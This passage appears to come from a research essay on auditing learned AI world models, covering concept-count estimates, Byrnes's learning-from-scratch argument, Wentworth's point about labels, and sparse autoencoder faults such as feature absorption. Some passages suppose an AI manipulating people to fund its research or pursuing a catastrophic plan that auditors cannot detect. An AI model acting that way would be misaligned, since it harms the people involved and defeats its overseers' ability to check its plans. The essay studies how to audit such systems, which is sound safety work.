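Landauer's method turns such scores into bits by assuming that memory files each picture under a random code. In a two-picture test, a person is unsure only if the new picture's code matches one already on file, and then guesses right half the time. An error rate of 8% would therefore mean that 16% of new pictures matched a stored code. With 2,500 codes on file, this would happen if there were about 14,000 possible codes, or 2 to the power of 13.8. This number measures how finely memory distinguishes pictures, not how many a person could hold,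 although Mollica and Piantadosi give it as the number of unique items that memory can encode.

Ferrara, Furlong and colleagues (2017) tested children of four and six with a similar design in *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood*, and the same method gives about 1,400 codes for them. These memories also fade. An experiment in *The effect of encoding task on the forgetting of object gist and details* found that people remembered the general idea of an object better than its details after ten minutes and after a day. After a week they had forgotten so much of the general idea that they remembered both about equally well.

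| Quantity | Estimate | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits retained over a lifetime | About 1 billion | Landauer | Extrapolates from short tests and omits skills |
| Bits in facts and everyday knowledge | Up to about 10 billion | *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge in the Brain* | Uses an encyclopaedia as a stand-in for a person |
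| Bits about one's native language | 12.5 million | Mollica and Piantadosi | Depends on an assumed number of dimensions |
| Words recognised at age 20 | 42,000 | Brysbaert and colleagues | Knowledge may be shallow |
| Word families at age 20 | 11,100 | Brysbaert and colleagues | Family borders are partly arbitrary |
| Object categories | 30,000 | Biederman | Assumes ten types per name |
| Pictures remembered out of 10,000 | About 6,600 | Standing | A rough description may be enough |
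| Distinct codes for pictures | About 14,000 | Brady and colleagues | Measures precision, not storage |

### Why the numbers differ and what words leave out

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from using different units. Mollica and Piantadosi's 40,000 words and 12 million bits describe the same vocabulary, at 300 bits per word. The random-code method gives about 14 bits for a remembered picture because it counts only the information a person needs to tell old pictures from new ones. A person may well retain more about a picture than that.

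Many experiments also test too few items to find a limit. Standing showed his participants 10,000 pictures, so his estimate of how many they remembered could not exceed 10,000. Vocabulary estimates are similarly limited by the length of the word list, though Brysbaert and colleagues doubt that a longer list would add much. A study that used a list of 117,000 German words estimated that native speakers know 73,000, a figure that is high partly because German writes more compounds as single words than English does.

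Vocabulary size is a poor measure of how many concepts a person has. Brysbaert and colleagues left names out of their count, though they think names would add thousands or tens of thousands for each person. They also left out most expressions whose meaning does not follow from their words, such as "kick the bucket", and estimate that a 20-year-old knows about 4,200 of these. About 5% of words have several unrelated meanings, and the test could not check whether people knew more than one.

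Other concepts, such as the household robot's latent for "not worth trying", have no word. The robot might also have a latent for the way one particular door sticks in wet weather. A person living in the house would know this too without needing a word for it. Biederman's ten types per name suggest how much a list of words can miss, even among visible objects.

Links between concepts are even more numerous. Among 50,000 concepts, about 1.25 billion pairs are possible. Most pairs are unrelated, but every useful concept links to several others. For example, a door has a handle, belongs to a house and blocks a route when locked. Mollica and Piantadosi observe that each dimension of meaning works almost like a yes-or-no question. On that reading, 40,000 words with 300 answers each amount to 12 million statements about what words mean. This count excludes facts about particular things, such as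 whether the back door is locked tonight.

### How many features researchers have found in transformers

Sparse autoencoders give a different kind of count, the number of features they learn from a model. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* described autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all trained on one middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A month later, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reported 16 million features from GPT-4. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, also from 2024, covers many layers of the company's small open models with more than 400 autoencoders. Together they contain over 30 million features, though many probably overlap. In 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used 30 million features spread across every layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

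Researchers choose the size of a dictionary before they train it, so the 34 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet are not a count of the model's concepts. About 65% of those features were dead, meaning they almost never became active, which leaves about 12 million. Larger dictionaries also tend to divide concepts more finely. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the next and eleven in the largest.

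Even a large dictionary can miss rare concepts. Anthropic's researchers found that a dictionary with N live features tended to have a feature for a concept only if the concept appeared at least about once every N tokens (words or pieces of words). To capture a concept that appeared once in a billion tokens, they would need roughly a billion live features. So 12 million is too high as a count of broad concepts and probably too low as a count of everything the model could distinguish.

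A language model has good reason to hold more concepts than a person, because it is trained on more text than a person could read. Brysbaert and colleagues calculate that someone who read for sixteen hours a day from birth would have read 2.1 billion words by the age of 20 and met about 292,000 different word forms. They estimate that a trillion-word collection of web pages contains about 9.6 million forms, including names and misspellings. That is about 33 times as many forms in about 490 times as much text. If the number of concepts grows with the amount of text in roughly the same way, a model trained on that collection would have dozens of times as many as any reader.

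### A range for concepts and links

A reasonable lower limit for one adult is 100,000 concepts. The 42,000 words and 4,200 expressions that Brysbaert and colleagues estimated are nearly half of that. Names, second meanings of words and some concepts that have no word could easily make up the rest. Allowing ten varieties for each named concept, as Biederman did for objects, would raise the total to between half a million and a million.

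Landauer's total of a billion bits gives a rough upper limit on how many concepts a person could hold. If all of those bits stored concepts at 300 bits each, the limit would be about 3.3 million. It rises to 20 million if a concept takes 50 bits (100 dimensions at half a bit each) and falls to 1 million if a concept takes 1,000 bits (500 dimensions at 2 bits each). Since memory must hold other things as well, 100,000 to 3 million is a defensible range.

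The number of links can be estimated in a similar way. Suppose a person has a million concepts. Identifying the concept at the other end of a link takes about 20 bits, and identifying one of 32 kinds of relation takes 5 more. A billion bits would then encode 40 million links, or 40 per concept. With 100,000 concepts and the same number of links each, the total would be 4 million. This range of 4 to 40 million excludes everything a person can work out without having stored it, such as that a piano will not fit through a cat flap. The upper figure also counts the same billion bits that were used to encode the concepts, which is consistent only because much of what makes a concept distinct is its links to others.

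These totals depend most on what counts as a concept. Counting "door" once, with every individual door as an example of it, gives a total near the lower limit. An auditor of the robot can't count this way, because the claim in question is about the back door. Landauer's factor-of-ten uncertainty matters next most, and affects the upper limits for both concepts and links. The number of neurons does not enter the calculation.

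A model that knows what one adult knows could therefore hold millions of concepts, but the evidence better supports hundreds of thousands. For a model trained on a trillion words, rough scaling from word forms would raise the range to about 3 million to 100 million, so "millions" would be a cautious estimate. That scaling comes from text, and nobody has measured how the number of concepts grows in a model that learns by moving around a house. Even for a million concepts, an auditor would need about 17,000 hours to label each one once at one minute per label.

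## Why a world model learned from scratch arrives without labels

An auditor has to label the entries of a learned world model because nobody labelled them when they formed. A programmer who adds a variable usually gives it a name that indicates its purpose, but a learning algorithm adds entries without naming them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, revised January 2026) that any AI modelled on the cortex will have this problem on a very large scale.

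### From an empty cortex to an unlabelled entry

Byrnes starts from the claim that the cortex stores nothing useful at birth, and that its signals help the animal no more often than random signals would. He says an innate learning algorithm then fills it with content over the animal's life. He compares the cortex to a blank flash drive, and to the hippocampus, since nobody can recall memories before they have any.

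An AI built on the same plan would start with an empty world model and end with a very large one. Its entries might include the fact that tyres are usually black, the exceptions, and a hunch about which method to try on a certain kind of mathematical problem. Since no person would have written these entries, none would come with a description.

This becomes a safety problem when designers want the AI to pursue a particular goal, such as curing Alzheimer's disease. Their code has to refer to the disease somehow, but the concept is at an unknown place in the learned structure, and early in training it may not exist. The makers of the household robot have the same problem on a smaller scale. They may want a rule that it must never lead a child out through the back door, but when they write the code, neither "child" nor "back door" has a location in the model that the rule could refer to. They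 can look for the locations later by showing the robot children and recording which units respond, but this is the same search the auditor does, with the same chances of error.

Byrnes points out that evolution had the same problem. Genes can't mark the concept "have many descendants" as desirable, because nothing in the genome determines which neurons will represent it, and some people never form the concept.

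Even in the parts of the brain that learn from scratch, Byrnes accepts that a great deal is innate, including the learning rules, the rules for producing signals from moment to moment, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each part learns. Fifty thousand patches of cortex could each have their own learning algorithm and still learn from scratch. He excludes the brainstem and hypothalamus from this claim because he thinks they work from birth. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to one that makes them run.

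Some of these innate circuits also change with experience. One circuit in rats and mice tracks roughly how many fights the animal has won and makes it more aggressive as that number rises. This tally presumably means the same thing in every animal that has it, so biologists need to work out its meaning only once. Evolution did not fix the meaning of a learned entry in the cortex, so an auditor who labelled a unit in one robot could not assume that the same unit meant the same thing in another robot with a different history.

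### Four lines of evidence

Byrnes gives four lines of evidence that the cortex learns from scratch, and he relies most on the least formal one. For years he has assumed that it does and tried to explain facts of neuroscience and psychology under that assumption. He reports that he keeps finding good explanations, whereas a wrong assumption would probably have led him to a dead end. Other people will find this evidence hard to weigh, because a flexible theory can fit many facts.

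Newborns offer a more direct test, because if the cortex is useless at birth, other parts of the brain must produce every useful thing a newborn does. Blumberg and Adolph (2023) conclude that the cortex does not control the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. This supports Byrnes's claim only for movement, since a cortex could hold useful content before it could move anything. Byrnes also warns that experiments on newborns are easy to misread. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music make them stick out their tongues too. Even a real ability may have been learned, since a three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds.

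The cortex also looks broadly similar across regions that do very different jobs, such as vision, language and planning. A single learning algorithm could explain this if each region learned its job from the input it received, much as transformers can learn to produce text, images or robot movements. Byrnes strongly believes the cortex is uniform in this sense but says opinions differ. Researchers distinguish about 180 areas, and he attributes their differences to different settings of the same algorithm.

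His remaining evidence comes from tiny neurons called granule cells, which combine their inputs in many different ways. Byrnes thinks the combinations are random at the finest scale. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which seems far too many for the genome to wire one by one, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a similar structure. Cells that receive a random mixture have to learn, by adjusting their own connections, before they can use it. This argument works best for the cerebellum and the hippocampus. Many but not all areas of the cortex have granule cells in their input layer, and Byrnes is not sure that the experimental evidence for randomness extends from flies to vertebrates.

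### What may be innate

Many researchers think animals are born with more than Byrnes allows. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that genes, not clever learning algorithms, account for most animal behaviour. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as one thing when the brainstem may work quite differently from the cortex.

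Zador also calculates that the genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. With about 10¹¹ neurons, naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 6 billion bits, about 600,000 times too few. Genes must therefore encode rules for growing the brain instead of a wiring diagram.

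That shortfall does not rule out innate concepts, because concepts take far less information to specify than connections. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that all the word meanings an adult knows take 12 million bits, which would fill 0.2% of the genome. The bigger obstacle, which Byrnes identifies, is that genes would have to attach each meaning to the right cells in a cortex whose fine wiring they do not control.

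Brain scans of infants suggest that some structure appears early. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports usable scans from 101 two-month-olds who were shown pictures from twelve categories, such as cats, trees and shopping carts. Responses in high-level visual cortex already separated animate from inanimate things, even after controlling for size, colour and shape. Their correlation with that distinction was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. The paper leaves open whether the infants learned these categories from two months of seeing or a biological mechanism set them up before birth.

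Experiments on monkeys separate the two influences better. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, found some organisation in the relevant part of the cortex at one month, while patches that respond selectively to faces emerged over the first year. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes macaques that spent their first year with masked caretakers and never saw a face. These monkeys developed no face regions, but their regions for hands, bodies and scenes formed in the same places as in other monkeys. The locations seem to be largely innate, while what the regions respond to depends on what the animal sees.

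Learning can also start before birth. *How to grow a self* cites evidence that foetuses already prefer face-like patterns and infers that genes must encode them, because a foetus sees so little. But *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns* (Albert, Schnabel and Field, 2008) proposes that the visual system trains itself on activity it generates before the eyes have seen anything. On this account, a cortex that looks ready at birth may have learned in the womb. Byrnes allows for such learning, but this makes his claim harder to test, since a useful response at birth no longer counts against it.

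Innate structure of this kind would give an auditor some coarse labels. An auditor who knew where the face region normally forms could guess that a unit there had to do with faces, but not whose face it responded to. A designer could build similar regions into an AI. A region reserved for doors in the household robot would narrow the auditor's search for its representation of the back door, but the robot would still have to learn which door that was and whether its owner locks it.

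Designers could also leave out innate structure and start from random weights, and then the dispute about the brain would not affect the result. Including innate structure might not change much either. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, networks that started from a compressed "genome" performed better at first but then improved along the same curve as networks that started from random weights. Either way, the robot would learn most of what it knew about its own house.

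### Ten million numbered nodes

As an example of what an auditor would face, Byrnes describes a world model that is an elaborate relative of a Bayesian network, a graph whose nodes stand for variables and whose links record how one variable affects the probability of another. The model has 10 million nodes and a billion links. One entry reads "NODE 1984357 implies NODE 9238572 with strength 0.16209". It means, roughly, that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nothing in the model shows this.

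A plan in this model is a list of a few thousand nodes, which might start with 6405951, 4505739, 3901796 and 3394766. Byrnes asks what procedure anyone could use to find out whether the plan will kill 200 million people.

His numbers are reasonable. Ten million nodes is within the rough range of 3 million to 100 million concepts for a model trained on a trillion words, and 100 links per node is two and a half times the 40 per concept estimated for a person. At 8 bytes per link, the model would take up 8 gigabytes, which is not large by current standards and fits on a phone.

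A world model learned from scratch is hard to read because an unlabelled node is surrounded by other unlabelled nodes. An auditor who looks up node 1984357 finds links to about a hundred other numbered nodes. But this example leaves out the lowest layer of a generative hierarchy, which predicts the camera's pixels. People can look at pixels, so an auditor could start there and work upwards.

Correctly naming every node would not settle the question about the plan either. A plan to keep a child away from the back door and a plan to lead the child through it might share almost all their nodes, including the child, the door and the handle. The auditor would also need to know how the plan combines them and what follows from it. Running the plan forward in the model would predict an outcome, but that outcome would also be a list of nodes that needed labels.

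### What labels do for logic and probability models

Many people think the kind of model Byrnes chose is easy to read. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that the labels create this impression. His example is a small network like those the causality researcher Judea Pearl uses in his writing. In it, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

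Wentworth then replaces the five names with random strings. The calculations do not change, because they never used the names, but the network becomes much harder to understand. He adds that the same network could describe his sleep. The season would affect the temperature of his room and how much he exercises, both would affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep would affect how much work he does the next day.

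Rain and the sprinkler both depend on the season and both affect the pavement, so swapping them leaves the graph's structure unchanged. Without the names, an auditor could not tell from the links alone which node was rain. The strengths of the links might help, since it rains more in spring, but only if the auditor already knew which value of the season node meant spring.

For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its internal variables to things in the world. He concludes that this is as hard for a node in a probability model as for a neuron in a neural network. He even thinks we are lucky that deep learning is ahead, because nobody mistakes its units for labelled ones. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

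The argument is right about labelling, but an audit has other steps. In a Bayesian network, the auditor knows what a link means and how the system uses it, so once someone has found a node, tracing its effect is straightforward. Researchers studying a neural network first have to discover which computation it performs. The argument also applies only to learned models. A game engine is a large and useful model of physical objects, and programmers can read it because other programmers wrote it and named its variables. The names are sometimes misleading, but readers can usually find out what the author meant.

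In a comment on Wentworth's post, Byrnes agrees with the point but thinks the title goes too far. If a probability model needs 5 unlabelled parameters and a deep network needs 5,000 for the same job, he says, the probability model is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, probably neither is interpretable. Today's probability models often have only a handful of parameters, but he expects models with general intelligence to have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections.

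### Checking a model that keeps changing

The robot would also keep learning after the audit. Byrnes estimates that a person consults their world model perhaps five times a second and edits it about as often, and he presumes that an AI running at human speed would do the same. Over 16 waking hours, that makes 288,000 edits. At 10 seconds per edit, reviewing one day's edits would take 800 hours, so each robot would need a hundred reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

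Ten seconds is an optimistic estimate for checking a link between two unlabelled nodes. At ten minutes per edit, each hour of the robot's activity would need 3,000 hours of checking. Byrnes adds that a firm that kept pausing its AI for inspection would lose to a less careful competitor running 100,000 copies at full speed. Even at 10 seconds per edit, checking 100,000 separate copies would take 10 million full-time reviewers.

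Five edits a second is probably too high an estimate of how much there is to check. At Landauer's two bits per second, a person would retain 115,200 bits over the same 16 hours. If the robot retained information at that rate and each new link took about 25 bits to record, it would gain about 4,600 lasting links a day. Checking them at 10 seconds each would take about 13 hours, which two people could manage.

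The two estimates differ so much because most edits do not last. An auditor could compare the weights at the start and end of each day and ignore changes that cancelled out. But learning changes many weights slightly instead of writing one link at a time, so a day's changes might not break down into 4,600 separate facts. The robot could also act at noon on something it learned that morning, before anyone had checked it.

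Byrnes asks how software might do the checking instead. If someone had already found and labelled the units that represent the back door, a program could easily flag every edit that involved them. But it would miss an edit elsewhere that changed what the robot did at the door, such as one that added the belief that the owner always wants fresh air.

### Understanding the learning rule instead

One response to unreadable content is to study how the system learns. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that people can write a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code that they can understand. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can usefully explain how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that brains are similar, and recommend that neuroscientists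 ask how the brain "learns to work".

They explain the contrast through compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any small set leaves out a lot that would improve play. Everyday knowledge is also hard to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. None of these facts follows from a general principle, so any system that knows them has to store them separately.

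Lillicrap and Kording argue that the learning rule is the right thing to study for building better networks, and they are probably right, but it is much less useful for an audit. Two robots can run the same learning rule even if only one has learned that the back door is locked, so an auditor cannot tell from the rule which one has learned it.

Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism about trained networks mostly concerns complete descriptions. They want an account that is short enough for people to communicate and that someone could use to do the task. An auditor who wants to check one claim about one door needs only a small part of such an account. In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording wrote that no existing method gave a good understanding of networks such as GPT-2. Researchers have since extracted millions of features from much larger models, though nobody could rebuild those models from the labelled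 features. Lillicrap and Kording also thought that trained networks might one day be understandable, and that strong modularity could make real brains easier to understand than artificial networks.

*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses whether weights that work well share properties that would allow a shorter description. It cites a study that predicted up to 95% of a network's weights from the other 5%. That would save storage, but the remaining 5% would be no easier for a person to label.

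### Smaller, constrained or symbolic models

Supporters of brain-like AI accept that a learned world model would be hard to read, but expect it to be more compact than a transformer and closer to the way people divide up the world. O'Doherty and colleagues give some support to the idea of shared concepts. A network trained on photographs matched the infants' responses better than an untrained one, and so did a network that learned without labels. Learners that see similar things may therefore arrive at similar categories. But these were ordinary image networks trained with backpropagation, so the finding does not favour a cortex-like design over others.

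Another reply is that designers who fully understood the learning algorithm could restrict what it learned. They might allow the system only the concepts its task required, so that an AI designing solar cells never reasoned about manipulating people. Byrnes doubts that this would work. An algorithm that can learn about cars by watching a street will also learn about people. Manipulating people may even help an AI design solar cells, by bringing in money for more experiments. The difference between advising someone and manipulating them does not depend on whether the model stores its knowledge as a graph or as weights.

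Designers can restrict a model's form, such as how many units are active at once, and its inputs. A robot without a microphone, for example, will not learn what voices sound like. Restricting particular concepts is much harder, because someone has to recognise an unwanted concept to remove it, and that requires labels the model doesn't have.

In *Research Agenda* (2025), Thane Ruthenis proposes to produce a readable world model with no agent attached. The model would be written in symbols, and studying it would be something like learning a huge codebase and a new physics textbook together. Ruthenis would build it by compressing a large and varied collection of data as far as possible, measuring the length of the result in a language people can read, such as Python.

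Ruthenis expects the shortest description to be well organised because it would state each shared fact only once. If every door in the robot's street has a handle, stating this once about doors in general takes less space than repeating it for each door. A neural network would be a poor description because each of its parameters adds to the length. The compressed model might still need concepts that people do not have, but Ruthenis thinks the shortest way to define them would be a chain of small steps from the starting language, which a reader could follow.

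Ruthenis cites people as evidence that such a model is possible, because they understand complicated things by breaking them into parts simple enough to hold in mind. But people can't explain everything they know. Byrnes mentions the thousands of habits a charismatic salesperson uses without being able to describe them, and Ruthenis concedes that parts of a human world model may be accessible only through intuition.

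Short descriptions can also be hard to read. Programmers who compete to write the shortest program for a task produce very obscure code. Ruthenis expects some of this and hopes that practical adjustments will reduce it. Lillicrap and Kording's balloons are a larger problem. If much of what a model knows can't be compressed, even the shortest description will be enormous and may include long tables of learned numbers. Its size would matter less if it were organised well enough for an auditor to find the back door without reading the rest.

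The proposal is at an early stage. Ruthenis considers the theory of learning abstractions from data well developed, but has no formal account yet of how to recognise a known abstraction in a new form. Ruthenis also has only preliminary ideas for sorting raw data into sets the method could learn from, and optimistically estimates that the work will take three to five years.

Byrnes thinks this comparison misses the point. Even if a brain-like model were easier to interpret than a language model, someone would still have to understand millions of entries, keep up with changes to them, and compete with firms that did neither. He likens it to choosing between asteroids 100 km and 150 km across. Anyone would choose the smaller, but either would kill everyone. He supports interpretability research as part of a larger plan and objects only to treating it as a reason not to worry about safety.

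The asteroid comparison suits his question about the plan of a few thousand nodes. If an auditor has to rule out every dangerous plan, a model that is ten times easier to read may still be far too hard. But the effort of checking a single claim varies by degrees, and a tenfold reduction could decide whether anyone does it. If it took 2,000 hours to check whether the robot represents the back door as locked, its maker would probably not bother, but a regulator might reasonably insist on the check if it took 200.

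## Sparse coding as a built-in list of features

Sparse coding represents each input with a few active elements from a large learned set, called a dictionary. If every element stood for one recognisable thing, the dictionary would be the list of features an auditor needs, and the activity at any moment would show which entries were in use. Sparse autoencoders give auditors of transformers a similar list, but researchers have to fit it after the transformer has been trained.

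### The 1996 objective

Neurons called simple cells, in the primary visual cortex, respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether sparseness could explain why. Their model describes a small image patch I as a weighted sum of dictionary elements φ_i with strengths a_i, and it minimises

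E = Σ (I − Σ a_i φ_i)² + λ Σ S(a_i / σ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second is a penalty on activity, where λ sets the size of the penalty and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried several functions for S, including |x| and log(1 + x²), and got similar results. All of these functions give a lower penalty when activity is concentrated in a few elements than when it is spread over many.

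For each patch, the model holds the dictionary fixed and adjusts the strengths until they stop changing:

change in a_i = b_i − Σ_j C_ij a_j − (λ/σ) S′(a_i / σ)

Here b_i measures how well element i matches the patch, C_ij measures how much elements i and j overlap, and S′ is the slope of S. The middle term makes overlapping elements compete.

Suppose two elements of length 1 have an overlap of 0.8, and the patch is an exact copy of element 1. Element 1 scores 1, and element 2 scores 0.8 only because it resembles element 1. Let S be |x| and the penalty (λ/σ) be 0.1. Element 1 settles at 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Subtracting element 1's contribution leaves element 2 with a score of 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, which is less than the penalty, so element 2 stays at zero and the loop correctly finds only element 1.

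Once the strengths settle, each element changes in proportion to the remaining error times its strength, a local learning rule like the one in predictive coding. Olshausen and Field trained 192 elements on about 400,000 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, from ten landscape photographs. Nearly all the elements became short edges, each at one place, angle and scale, much like the preferred stimuli of simple cells. The reconstruction error was 10% of the variance in the images. The method also recovered the known parts from which Olshausen and Field had built artificial images, even when those parts overlapped.

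They measured sparseness with kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large. Kurtosis was 20 for the trained dictionary and 7 for a random one. Even 7 is well above the value for a bell curve, because the penalty makes activity sparse whatever the dictionary's elements are. Sparse activity is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has learned anything.

A person could label all 192 elements in an afternoon by looking at them. But the labels would be descriptions like "edge, tilted left, near the top", and the household robot's auditor wants to find a feature that represents "locked".

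### The same objective, fitted afterwards

A sparse autoencoder applies nearly the same objective to the activity x inside another network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form as the average over many inputs of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

where x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec is the reconstruction and z = f(W_enc x + b_enc) holds the strengths. The function f sets negative values to zero, and the W and b terms are learned weights and constants.

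| | Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What it reconstructs | Pixels in an image patch, I | Activity inside another network, x |
| Dictionary | Elements φ_i | Columns of W_dec |
| Strengths | a_i, positive or negative | z_i, never negative |
| Charge for activity | λ Σ S(a_i / σ) | λ Σ \|z_i\|, or a fixed limit on how many are active |
| How it finds the strengths | Repeated adjustment | One pass through a learned encoder |

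If S is |x|, the two objectives differ only in scaling. One practical difference is that the autoencoder has no loop in which elements compete, so in the example with two overlapping elements, its encoder would have to silence element 2 in a single step. It could do so by responding only to the part of element 2 that element 1 lacks. But with thousands of overlapping elements in a few thousand dimensions, no encoder can avoid all the overlaps at once.

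In sparse coding, anything that reads only the strengths has no access to the reconstruction error, the part they leave out. But a sparse autoencoder sits outside the network it describes, so the network can still use what the dictionary missed. The trained autoencoders in the *Sanity Checks* experiments explained about 85% of the variance in a language model's activity, and the other 15% could affect what the model wrote. Researchers who test these dictionaries often add the missing part back so that the model's output does not change.

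A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can omit facts that the robot uses, so an auditor who reads the robot's state from it has to allow for gaps. A built-in sparse code contains everything available to layers that have no other input, though its features may still be hard to name.

### Adding sparsity to a predictive hierarchy

Olshausen and Field point out that the charge for activity can be read as a prior, an expectation the model has before it sees the image. This one amounts to expecting most elements to be absent. A latent in a predictive-coding hierarchy already has an expectation from the layer above, and the sparse prior adds a second one. With every variance set to 1, the energy becomes

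E = ½ Σ (x_l − μ_l)² + Σ λ_l |x_l|

In the earlier example, with an input of 10, a weight of 2 and a prediction of 3 from above, the latent settled at 4.6. A penalty of λ = 1 lowers that to 4.4. When the evidence is weak, the penalty can set the latent to exactly zero. For example, with an input of 0.4 and a prediction of 0 from above, the latent would otherwise settle at 0.16. Because the penalty removes weak values like this one, an auditor has far fewer small values to interpret.

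The penalty also breaks the tie between using separate latents for "locked" and "dark outside" and using two latents that each mix the facts, since both versions have the same energy without it. Suppose each separate latent is 1 when its fact holds and 0 otherwise. When only one fact holds, the separate version has a total activity of 1 and the mixed version about 1.41. When both hold, the separate version has 2 and the mixed version still has about 1.41. The mixed version therefore has lower total activity on average if both facts hold in more than about 41% of the cases where either does. In a house whose owner locks up every evening, the penalty could produce the mixed latent that an auditor would mislabel.

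*Sparse deep predictive coding captures contour integration capabilities* (Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-layer hierarchy of this kind that models the first two visual areas of the cortex. The network minimizes each layer's prediction errors plus λ times that layer's total activity. A factor called the feedback strength sets how strongly the second layer's prediction influences the first layer. After each step of inference, the network subtracts a fixed amount from each latent and sets any negative result to zero.

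Boutin and colleagues trained one version of the network on 5,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles and another on 721 photographs of faces, all centred and taken under standard conditions. The network is convolutional, so it reuses the same features at every position in the image. It has 64 features in the first layer and 128 in the second. If each feature is counted once per position, the layers have roughly 500,000 and 800,000 units for one of the datasets, compared with 20 and 32 in Rao and Ballard's original model.

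In both versions the first layer learned edges, plus some blurrier features for texture and colour. On faces, the second layer learned eyes, noses and mouths, which are easy to name, but on animals and vehicles it learned only longer edges. Boutin and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the animal and vehicle photographs, which show objects at many distances and angles. The easily named features came from an unusually regular set of images, and a robot's camera would produce images more like the varied set.

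Two layers are too few to tell whether features such as "bird" or "truck" would appear in higher layers. The second layer also kept less detail. On a scale where 1 means identical to the original, images rebuilt from the first layer scored about 0.9, while those rebuilt from the second scored about 0.4 for varied photographs and 0.6 for faces.

Both sparsity and feedback from the second layer helped the first layer clean up noisy images. With heavy noise, the similarity score for the varied photographs rose from 0.03 without feedback to 0.06 with the strongest feedback, a consistent gain that still left the images badly degraded. For clean images, stronger feedback made the first layer slightly less accurate, because the second layer's expectations partly replaced what was in the picture.

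### Features that split and features that absorb others

Researchers have found several faults in sparse autoencoders, and a built-in code would share any that come from the sparsity objective. One is feature splitting, which turned the single San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest dictionary into eleven in the largest. Splitting is often harmless, since an auditor can find the parts, but it lengthens the list. The general entry can also disappear. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary that has entries for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

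Absorption is more serious, because an entry appears to stand for a general concept but fails to respond to some cases of it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary entry for Google's Gemma 2 2B that responded to words starting with S but not to "short". The model still represented the first letter of "short", but through another entry that responded to variants of that word. When they removed the starts-with-S component from this second entry, the entry no longer significantly affected the model's answer. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

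They reproduced the fault with four artificial features and four dictionary entries. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When they made one feature occur only alongside a second, more general one, the entry for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present.

The arithmetic resembles the case of "locked" and "dark", except that here the penalty is never lower with separate entries. Every locked door is also shut. With separate entries for "locked" and "shut", a locked door has a total activity of 2. If the "locked" entry absorbs the direction for "shut", it alone can represent a locked door with an activity of about 1.41, while a door that is only shut has an activity of 1 either way. A fixed limit on the number of active entries also favours the combined version, because a locked door then uses one active entry instead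 of two. *C²R* (2026) states as a lemma, for both kinds of limit, that the objective strictly favours splitting and absorption at equal reconstruction quality.

These two faults therefore come from the sparsity objective, and a built-in code trained with the same penalty would tend to produce them too. The robot's "shut" latent could be zero for every locked door, so if the back door were locked, an auditor checking that latent would wrongly conclude that the robot doesn't represent the door as shut. The layer above might partly counter this by predicting that the door is shut, but its weights also adapt to whatever code the layer below has learned.

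Building the code in does change what absorption means. In a transformer, the full "shut" direction is still present, and a simple classifier trained on the activity can find it. Chanin and colleagues found that such classifiers identified first letters better than any dictionary entry did. In a built-in code, a "shut" latent that fails to activate for some shut things is how the model stores the fact. The auditor reads the latent accurately but gives it the wrong label.

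*C²R* tries to reduce both faults by adding a term to the objective that compares entries across many inputs, whereas the usual penalty treats each input separately. A predictive hierarchy could use such a term too, though comparing many inputs at once suits a data centre better than a robot that sees one moment at a time.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

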